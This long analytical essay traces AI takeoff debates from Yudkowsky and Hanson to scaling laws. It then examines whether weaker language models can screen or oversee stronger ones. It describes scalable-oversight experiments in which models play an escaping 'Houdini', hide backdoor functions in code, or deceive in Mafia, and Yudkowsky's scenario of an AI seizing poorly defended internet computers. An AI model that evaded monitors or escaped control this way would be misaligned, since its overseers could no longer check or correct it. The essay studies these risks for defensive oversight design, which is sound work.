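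In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) assumed a single seed AI as his default scenario and thought an "ultrarapid takeoff" was the most likely outcome. He therefore ruled out any safety measure that relies on the AI having limited intelligence, because such a measure might work very well for a while but would eventually fail completely. He also advised designers to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force, and that one unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage.

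Yudkowsky's rule counts against a screening model that people trust because it is weak, if that model is also a seed AI and will not stay weak. Developers could avoid this problem by freezing a copy of an early version, but in an ultrarapid takeoff the copy would be out of date almost as soon as they made it.

### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom gave the mechanism a formula in *Superintelligence*. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* state it as follows:

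Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power (O) is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance (R) is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Intelligence (I) grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R. If people supply all the effort at a steady rate and R stays constant, intelligence rises in a straight line.

Once the AI does the work itself, O grows with I. If O = cI for some constant c, and R is still constant, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69R/c units of time. If R also rises in proportion to I, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, the two effects cancel and growth is linear again. If R falls as the AI gets smarter, growth is faster than exponential.

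The formula doesn't predict which of these will happen. Yudkowsky had treated the same unknown as an economic problem about the returns an AI gets from reinvesting its thinking in its own ability to think. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) analysed limits on computation that would restrict self-improvement. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion complained that Bostrom gave no idea of when the AI's own contribution would overtake everyone else's. Another asked how anyone would measure intelligence, and whether a computer that calculates twice as many square roots is twice as smart.

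"A quarter of human level" has no exact meaning, but it helps to show why the speed of improvement matters. An AI at that level needs two doublings to reach human level, which would take three years if its ability doubles every 18 months and two days if it doubles daily.

Suppose developers freeze a copy of the AI at a quarter of human level and spend six months testing it as a screening model. If ability doubles every 18 months, the AI they want to screen will be 1.26 times as capable as the copy when the tests end. If it doubles every month, the AI will be 64 times as capable. In general, after a test of length T, the AI will be 2^(T/D) times as capable as the copy, where D is the doubling time. With daily doubling, the formula would not hold for the full six months because the AI would reach the limits of its hardware long before the tests ended.

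The developers could pause the stronger AI while they test the copy, as Vinge's masters could have paused their prisoner. But they would have to notice the takeoff in time, and a competitor might not pause.

Bostrom defined takeoff as the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called it slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A screening model too weak to deceive people would probably have to come from before AI reached human level, a period these categories don't cover.

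### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) republished a long series of blog posts from late 2008 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this forecast. They used "foom" to mean an AI's very rapid improvement of itself.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving one another that it works in secret until it can dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to attempting this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded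 that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools left the engineers' brains unchanged, whereas a seed AI would improve the intelligence that makes the improvements. A weak AI would make no progress, he argued, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, but an AI above some threshold would keep improving itself.

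They also disagreed about where a mind's ability comes from. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture on deep insights. Hanson replied that this did not establish how much of a mind's ability comes from its architecture and how much from its content, or how easily anyone could find better architectures. The answer affects whether a weaker AI would be available to screen outputs. If ability comes mostly from content, AIs improve as they accumulate knowledge, and there are plenty of mediocre ones to buy at any time. If it comes mostly from architecture, an AI may be nearly useless until somebody finds the missing insight.

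Hanson's takeoff was gradual in that many parties would share in it, but it could still be fast. Yudkowsky took him to be predicting an economy that doubled every month after the next great innovation. If AI improved at that rate, it would go from a quarter of human level to human level in two months. But developers in such a world could buy a screening model from someone else instead of making one from the AI they were worried about.

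Yudkowsky was less committed to extreme speed than his reputation suggests. Hanson described his scenario as sixty doublings in about a week, or one every 2.8 hours, and Yudkowsky said that didn't sound right. He expected it to take some years to push an AI to the critical point, after which it would improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had nanotechnology. He wrote that a two-year foom would still support his argument. A millionfold improvement in two years means a doubling about every five weeks. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

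### The soft takeoff keyhole

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Spending the interest gives linear growth, y = mt, while reinvesting it gives exponential growth, dy/dt = my. Yudkowsky expected a system that fed its improvements back into itself either to run out of improvements or to "go FOOM". A soft takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, a narrow target he called the soft takeoff keyhole.

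A reader objected that the equation has no keyhole, because m can take any value. This is mathematically correct. The equation holds for a doubling every 18 months (m is 0.46 a year) and for a doubling every day (m is about 253 a year).

Yudkowsky's better argument was about timescales. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. These are only four powers of ten apart, though people regard a week and a century as very different lengths of time, and he saw no reason for an AI's growth to fall in that narrow range. Another reader answered that people would do all the early work on the AI at human speed, perhaps for many years. That seems right for the stage that matters to screening, when the AI is still too weak to contribute much.

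Yudkowsky also described how a slow stage could end abruptly. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years, so it takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, the improvements will take five years instead of fifty. Each later improvement then has a larger effect because it runs on more hardware. A working box would block this route, which is an argument for boxing an AI while it still looks harmless.

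His evidence for a threshold came partly from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. A few final changes to the design of a mind might therefore make an enormous difference. He called this only a light suggestion, since the two lineages had been separate long enough for much complex adaptation.

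### Christiano's case for gradual takeoff

Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, but this became less plausible as machine learning advanced faster than brain uploading. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the leading gradualist is now Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who revisited some of Hanson's arguments in 2018 and added his own.

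Christiano's basic argument is that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse general AI would affect the world almost as much as a better one. The worse version should therefore come first and change a great deal before the better one exists. He thought history supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. By the test he proposed, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even his slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards.

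He considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument on the other side, but still weak. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so their failure at it is little evidence of how that ability grows when somebody is trying to increase it. AI developers would be trying to make every version useful. This is a good reply. It also applies to screening, because a company that can sell a mediocre reader has a reason to build one.

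Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a later model by Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from doing a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Three years is enough time to test and use a screening model, if one of those early systems can screen outputs.

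### Chess programs and Cyc

The programs of the time gave people little reason to expect an AI with mediocre reading ability. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess, and Babcock and colleagues noted that people outperformed it even at simple tasks outside chess. Expert systems applied rules that their builders had collected from specialists, and each covered a narrow subject. Cyc, the store of logical statements that Goertzel and Pitt admired, was broader, but Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear it even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

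None of these could have screened the boxed oracle's drug design. Deep Blue could not take a recipe as input. If someone entered the drug's structure in the right format, an expert system on toxic chemicals might flag it for matching one of its rules, but the system could not read the oracle's reasons.

Chess programs that rely on search usually need exponentially more computing time to gain rank steadily, while people seem to gain rank in proportion to the time they spend studying. In Bostrom's terms, the recalcitrance of such programs, or their resistance to improvement, rises steeply. Yudkowsky saw this as a sign that the method was crude and that a program that captured the regularities of a problem would do much better. An observer in 2008 could reasonably expect decades of narrow programs, followed by the sudden arrival of a self-improving AI.

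### Time to use a reader, and a reader to use

A hard takeoff rules out a weak screening model only if it begins before AIs can read. Yudkowsky expected the real "foom", or rapid self-improvement, when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* remarked that this might give people years or decades of warning. That period might also give them a screening model, since an AI slightly too weak to rewrite the textbook could presumably read it. But Yudkowsky allowed that the AI might reach this point during a rapid improvement that had started at a more primitive level, and then the stage when it could serve as a screener could be over in hours.

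A soft takeoff would give developers more time, but not necessarily an AI that could screen outputs. Suppose AI improves for fifty years as chess programs did, one subject at a time. Developers would have excellent programs for predicting toxicity and finding bugs, but none that could judge an arbitrary plan written in English. If understanding written English is AI-complete, then however slowly the field moves, the first program that can do it will be too capable for its operators to trust on the grounds that it is weak.

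The *Superintelligence 6* discussion came close to this problem in 2014. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI able to read very fast would learn a great deal if someone gave it access to the internet. A participant asked why such an AI would not have read most of the internet already, while it was still stupid and learning to read. Another replied that perhaps AIs below human level "just can't read at all", but admitted that someone would then have to explain the sudden jump. Language models later showed that the first participant's guess was better.

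## The series of language models that came instead

From 2018, OpenAI trained its GPT models on large parts of the internet while they were still bad at most of what people do. Engineers built each model, whereas a seed AI was supposed to redesign itself. They usually made each one larger than the last, and they could keep the earlier ones. By 2023, one of the models could read two pages about a new drug and comment on each step. About three years later, OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics.

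### Predicting the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text up to some point, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens of written text.

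Nobody programs in any grammar or chemistry. The model picks up some of both because they help it to predict sentences about enzymes.

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and the transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI kept this design with small changes while it increased the size of the models and the amount of training text. Successive models therefore shared the same architecture, kind of data and training method.

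| Model | Year | Parameters | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | Classify sentences and answer questions about a passage, after extra training for each task |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | Write coherent paragraphs |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Pick up a new task from a few examples in its input |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | Not published | Hold a fluent conversation |
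| GPT-4 | 2023 | Not published | Get better answers by first reasoning in writing |

The descriptions from GPT-2 onwards follow OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes GPT-2 less favorably, as barely able to write a coherent paragraph.

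GPT-2 would have been no use to a chemist who wanted a screening model, because it continued whatever text it received and could not reliably follow instructions. With GPT-3, the chemist could have given it a few passages labelled "suspicious" or "innocent" and asked for a label on the next one, though many of its labels would have been wrong. GPT-4 could follow a plain English description of the screening task and list the steps in a recipe that do not help make the stated product.

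### Scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls in a regular way as models grow. *Pretraining Scaling in Large Language Models* gives their formula for size:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and N_c and α are constants estimated from experiments. The formula assumes that the model has enough data. Similar formulas relate loss to the amounts of training text and computing.

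The exponent α for size was about 0.076, so making a model ten times as large cuts the loss by about 16 per cent (10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84). GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, for which the formula gives a cut of about 30 per cent. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times as large. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance was high. Developers who wanted a much better model had to raise much more money first, which helps to explain why they increased the size of their models in stages.

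For two years, developers enlarged their models much faster than the training text. According to *Scaling Laws*, GPT-3 and later models with up to 530 billion parameters all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and concluded that enlarging models so much faster than the text was a poor use of computing power. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. As kube-dojo's *The Scaling Laws* reports, it outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same computing budget.

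Hoffmann's result also reduced the compute needed to run a model that could process text well. The compute a model of this type uses per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so Chinchilla needed about a quarter as much as Gopher to process a page.

The scaling laws predicted loss, but not which abilities would come with it. Pachocki wrote that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Yudkowsky made the same point more sharply in a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saying that not one person on Earth had predicted it. Someone who knew the formula in 2020 could expect models to get better at predicting text, but could not deduce that they would read competently years before they could do mathematics competently.

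### Small steps, and breadth before strength

Five facts about this history made a screening model practical. Models' abilities rose in steps, and models could handle many kinds of tasks before they became strong. They wrote their plans and answers in ordinary language. Small models were cheap, and older ones remained usable. AI could have developed without one or more of these features.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one capability score. From March 2025 to March 2026, the highest score rose from 144.6 to 158.6 in eight steps, the largest of them 2.8 points, so there was always a model only slightly weaker than the best.

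A single algorithmic discovery, of the kind Yudkowsky expected, could have produced human-level AI on the computers of the day, with no intermediate models between chess programs and the AI whose outputs needed screening. The transformer was also a discovery, but it needed enormous amounts of text and computing power before it could do much, so weaker versions came first.

The closest thing to such a jump came in 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. In this second stage of training, a model attempts problems and a program rewards it for success. Kaplan, by then chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published figures for the effect in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of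 Epoch AI's index. That gap is more than five times the largest step in Epoch AI's own list, although the two scales are not identical. GPT-4o still existed, however, and could read what o1 wrote.

Language models were broad because their training text ranged from recipes to court rulings to arguments about football. A model that has to predict all of it picks up a little chemistry, law and football before it is good at anything. According to Second Thoughts, language models had passed human scores on one test of reading comprehension by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

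AI could instead have become strong in one subject after another. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and without any training on text. Within three days it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A drug-design program built this way might be far better than any chemist and still be unable to read. People would then have no weak general AI that could read and screen its outputs, but they would also have less need for one, because a program that outputs only molecules cannot write a persuasive case for them.

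### Plans in ordinary language

Babcock and colleagues had thought semantic tripwires infeasible because nobody knew how a general AI would represent a plan. Language models write down part of a plan in readable text. They learned from human text, so they answer in human languages, and from GPT-4 onwards they got better answers by writing out intermediate steps. One model can read another's output without a special translation program like the one Goertzel and Pitt had to design for OpenCog.

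Artificial evolution, one of the routes that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered in 2012, could have produced AIs much harder to read than language models. Suppose researchers breed programs in a simulated world and keep those that survive longest. The programs might develop signals for food and danger, but nothing would make those signals resemble English. Researchers could save weaker ancestors at every stage and still have nothing that could interpret the signals the descendants sent one another.

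An emulated brain, by contrast, would speak the language of the person whose brain the developers had copied and would know something about most subjects from the first day. But its unspoken plans would exist only as activity among simulated neurons.

Written reasoning is also incomplete. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan conceded that models with stronger pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict the next word, can do more reasoning without putting it into text. This is a serious limit for anyone who wants to know what a model intends, but it matters less for a model screening a finished drug recipe, since the recipe has to contain every step the chemist will carry out.

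### Cheap readers that stay available

Small language models work, though less well than large ones. If only large models worked, every screening model would cost about as much as the system it screened. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found that, with suitable training settings, the loss curves of models of different sizes match after a simple rescaling. A developer who has worked out how to train a large model can therefore train a small one without starting again.

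Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* observed that by late 2024 the leading laboratories were releasing surprisingly capable small models rather than dramatically better large ones. They now sell families of models in several sizes. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced a flagship called Sol, a middle model called Terra and a cheap one called Luna.

Small models have also become cheaper to train. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard. Between May 2024 and 2026, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes on the same type of hardware. The resulting model is far too weak to screen a drug design, but the contest gives an idea of how much cheaper it can become to reach a fixed level of ability.

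*The Price of Progress* (2025) points out, however, that a reasoning model may cost less per token and still cost more overall because it writes so many tokens. A screening model that reasons at length about every message could cost as much as the oracle.

Brain emulation would not have offered a cheaper, less capable version. Running a tenth of a chemist's brain would not produce a chemist with a tenth of the skill. Developers could have saved money by running the whole emulation slowly, but a slow emulation is as clever as a fast one and just as able to deceive, so they could not have trusted it on the grounds that it was weak.

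Older language models remain usable because training a new one does not alter them. A model is a file of parameters that its developer can run again years later. For example, OpenAI published a loss figure for GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, on the dataset it now uses to track progress. Companies withdraw old models from sale for business reasons, but they can keep the files. Operators who want a screening model can choose one whose faults people have had years to find.

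This fact is the least accidental of the five, because developers could just as easily have saved early copies of a seed AI. In a hard takeoff, though, those copies would soon have been out of date.

### What the gradualists foresaw

Hanson and Christiano could fairly object that they had expected some of this, including mediocre systems on the market and progress shared among many parties. In November 2026, Microsoft tested one of its own models on OpenAI's dataset, and thezvi quotes the result as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which a rival had released months before.

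The objection succeeds for the steps. It also largely succeeds for low cost and the survival of older models, since most ordinary software would share both features. It is much weaker for breadth and language. Hanson was thinking of emulated brains rather than programs trained on text, and Christiano's argument that worse versions come first would apply equally to chess programs or robots.

### The faster fall in loss in 2026

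OpenAI tracks its models by log-perplexity, the average of −ln p over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The text in this case is the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent.

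METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to the 13 models in OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The fall from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would take one year at the new rate, compared with almost seven at the old rate.

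It is less clear how far this applies to AI in general. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. The data fit this account. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier, so the slow period was unusually slow. Pachocki himself attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research.

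According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. It adds that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, and that two broad capability indexes show no break at the same point. An earlier acceleration is better established: Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Progress is fast on all of these measures, but the factor of seven reflects both OpenAI's recovery and the speed of the field.

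### A proposal to limit the steps

Pachocki published the data to support his proposal that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass each one until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects new transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for limits of this kind.

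On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But he argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning. In his best example, as Faisal reports it, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and an index score of 137, while o3 had a higher loss of 0.902 and a score of 149. A limit between those two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, stresses two of Kaplan's other worries, that developers held back on pretraining would have an incentive to push reinforcement learning harder, and that they could spend the pause finding better ways to train.

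Kaplan would combine a capability score for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately suggested that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. Operators who rely on a screening model could use that time to test how well it screens the new model's outputs.

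### When the previous model falls too far behind

The capability gap between a new model and its predecessor depends on how fast models improve and how long developers wait between them. Under the old trend, two OpenAI models trained a year apart differed by about 0.022 in log-perplexity. Under the new trend, OpenAI could keep the gap that small by producing a model every seven weeks. But operators would then have only seven weeks, instead of a year, to study each model before relying on it to judge the next.

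If they insisted on six months of study, the best model would be 0.011 ahead of the screening model when they finished at the old rate, and 0.078 ahead at the new rate. The second figure is close to the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which was 0.08. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a measure of software tasks on which GPT-3.5 could do work that takes a programmer about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 could do work that takes four minutes.

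This comparison may be too reassuring. No model can reach a loss of zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Pachocki expects that near the lowest possible loss, which is unknown, a small fall in loss will bring a large gain in intelligence. Reinforcement learning can also widen the gap without changing the loss.

Operators may also be unable to tell how wide the gap is. In early 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, twice as long as those the previous leader, GPT-5.2, could do. But Lee reports that the plausible range ran from 5 hours to 66, so the new model could have been slightly weaker than GPT-5.2 or able to do tasks eleven times as long. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI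 research were becoming harder to measure.

The judge can be a small model from the new family, as Luna is to Sol, instead of last year's model. The small model benefits from most of the same advances, so the capability gap between the judge and the model it judges need not widen as progress speeds up. Similarly, IT之家 reports that Kaplan expects monitors in general to keep catching specific kinds of misbehaviour if developers make them stronger as the models grow. However, people know the small model less well than last year's because it is as new as the system it judges, and it may be too capable for operators to trust on the grounds that it is weak. The shared training recipe may also give the two models the same blind spots.

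A small model keeps up with a larger one in the same family only if the advance that improved the larger model also works at small sizes. Most advances so far have worked at both scales. Pachocki thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one he saw in mathematics. If one of those advances helped only the largest models, developers would face something close to the sudden discovery Yudkowsky feared, except that they would already have many weaker models to read the new model's outputs.

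## Experiments on weaker and similar models as judges

A screening model is weaker than the oracle it screens and may well come from the same family. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much each of these limits a model's ability to oversee another. Weaker models can guide stronger ones to some extent, but their success tends to fall as the capability gap widens. Models also make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies built them.

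### Training a strong model on a weaker one's answers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI wanted to study people supervising AIs cleverer than themselves before such AIs existed, so they used a small language model in place of the people.

They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. Next they trained a much larger model on those labels and tested it against the correct answers. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do. They scored each experiment by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

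Gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the small supervisor gets 60 per cent right, the student 75 per cent and the properly trained copy 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that does no better than its supervisor scores zero.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and shared its general architecture and training text. The computing power used to train them spanned seven orders of magnitude.

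| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What else helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the figure for the widest gap from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
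| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra practice at predicting the text of the conversations added 10 to 20 points |

The large models did better than their teachers because they had already learned much of what the tasks required, and the labels served mainly to identify the task. But a student that trains on flawed labels for too long starts to copy the flaws. In the preference task, when the gap between teacher and student was wide, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that the main limits come from the quality of the weak model and from overtraining on its labels.

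Researchers outside OpenAI have reproduced the language results. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiment on 12 pairs of publicly available models and 15 tasks. On average the supervisors scored 79.2 per cent, the students 82.5 and the properly trained copies 86.3, so the students recovered about 46 per cent of the gap.

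The poorest results came from predicting people's preferences, the task closest to a screening model's job because it involves judging free-form answers. Even the good results may overstate how well the method works. Burns and colleagues warned that their models had probably seen people do similar tasks in the training text, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work for a future model to learn from. The students also had no aims of their own. The experiment shows that a weak model can bring out a strong one's ability, which is easier than judging a strong model that may be trying to mislead it.

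### Success rates at a gap of 400 points

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made the stronger model an opponent. They had many pairs of language models play games in which a "guard" tries to catch or contain the other model, called "Houdini".

They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the guard's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the guard wins with probability

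P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Each model had one rating as a guard and another as an opponent, since it might be better at one role than the other. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating both ratings to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model whose general rating was 400 points above the first guard's.

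| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers have to identify the hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is less than two percentage points above chance, since a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. It looks far better than the rates for the other games, where a player who acts at random almost never wins.

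As general ability increased, the guards' ratings rose faster than their opponents' in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, so oversight became easier when both sides improved together. In Backdoor Code, the opponents' ratings rose faster. An operator therefore can't use results on one kind of output to infer a safe capability gap for another.

These success rates are much too low to rely on, but they don't directly predict how often a screening model would succeed. The opponents misbehaved because the researchers told them to, the hidden functions were often obvious to people, and in Wargames a third model narrated the story and decided who had won. A real oracle might try harder than these players, but it might also be limited to a short answer, with the operators choosing the question and setting the rules.

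*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives another reason to be careful about replacing people with weaker models. The experiment compared the two kinds of judge in debates where Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The human judges were not experts in the subjects, and the AI judges ranged from small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.2. The debates helped the people correct their judgments but did not help the weaker models.

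Weaker judges do better when they only have to detect a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that a judge's blind spots largely cancel if it applies the same test to two versions of a model. Suppose the judge overlooks three bad answers in ten. If the true rate of bad answers doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, the judge reports a rise from 7 to 14 per cent. Both figures are too low, but they still show the doubling. Operators could use an old model to compare a new oracle with its predecessor. The method fails if the change consists entirely of answers the judge overlooks, or if the oracle can tell that it is being tested.

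### How many links a chain should have

Engels and colleagues also modelled a chain of overseers much like the one Armstrong proposed in 2007, multiplying the links' success rates together.

Their model answers a question that the arithmetic of Armstrong's chain left open, namely when more links help. Take the simple case in which guards and opponents gain equally from general ability. Let A be the guard's rating advantage over an opponent of the same general ability, and let n links divide a total gap of G points equally. Each guard is then A − G/n points ahead of the model it oversees, and the whole chain succeeds with probability

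P = [1 + 10^(−(A − G/n)/400)]^(−n)

Suppose the total gap is 2,000 points and A is 800. A guard then beats an equally able opponent 99 per cent of the time, but a single guard facing the strongest model is 1,200 points behind and succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. With ten links, each guard is 600 points ahead and succeeds 97 per cent of the time, so the chain succeeds 73 per cent of the time. This strongly supports Armstrong's idea of going up in small steps.

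If A is zero, the game favours neither side, and the same steps make success less likely. Each of the ten guards is 200 points behind its opponent and wins 24 per cent of the time, so the chance that all ten win is less than one in a million. A single guard would succeed once in 100,000 attempts.

Adding links eventually makes the chain less safe, even in games that favour the guard. A guard can misjudge an AI no cleverer than itself, so every link adds some risk, however small the difference in ability between the guard and the AI it judges. When the guards' advantage, G, is large, the best number of links is about G × ln 10 / 400, or one for every 174 points. In a game that favours neither side, a player rated 174 points above the other would win 73 per cent of the time.

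In the fitted results for Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of links rose as the gap widened. For Backdoor Code, two links were best for a middle range of gaps and one for wider gaps. More links slowed the fall in success but didn't prevent it. The 95 per cent per link in the earlier example of Armstrong's chain looks optimistic compared with these figures. Like that example, the calculation treats the links as independent.

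In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried a real chain, passing the labels through two models of intermediate size before training the largest. This improved the chess results, especially for the largest students, but helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on the preference task. Chess was the task where students recovered less as the gap between supervisor and student grew, so it had the most to gain from smaller steps. However, their chain passed on answers to puzzles, while Armstrong's would pass on judgments about whether an AI is trustworthy, for which nobody has a set of correct answers.

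### Two checkers that each miss one case in ten

If one screening model misses too much, operators can add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same cases.

Suppose each checker misses a share p of harmful answers, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is zero if they are independent and one if they always coincide. The chance that both miss the same answer is

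P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of harmful answers and their misses are independent, 1 per cent of harmful answers get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent.

One checker lets through 100 of 1,000 harmful answers. An independent second checker catches 90 of those, while one whose errors are correlated with the first's catches 45. The correlated checker is still worth having, but operators who assumed independence would expect 10 harmful answers to reach the gatekeeper, when 55 would.

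Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some built critical systems from several programs, written by different people to the same specification, and let the programs vote. The theory assumed that the programs would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a large test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

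Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

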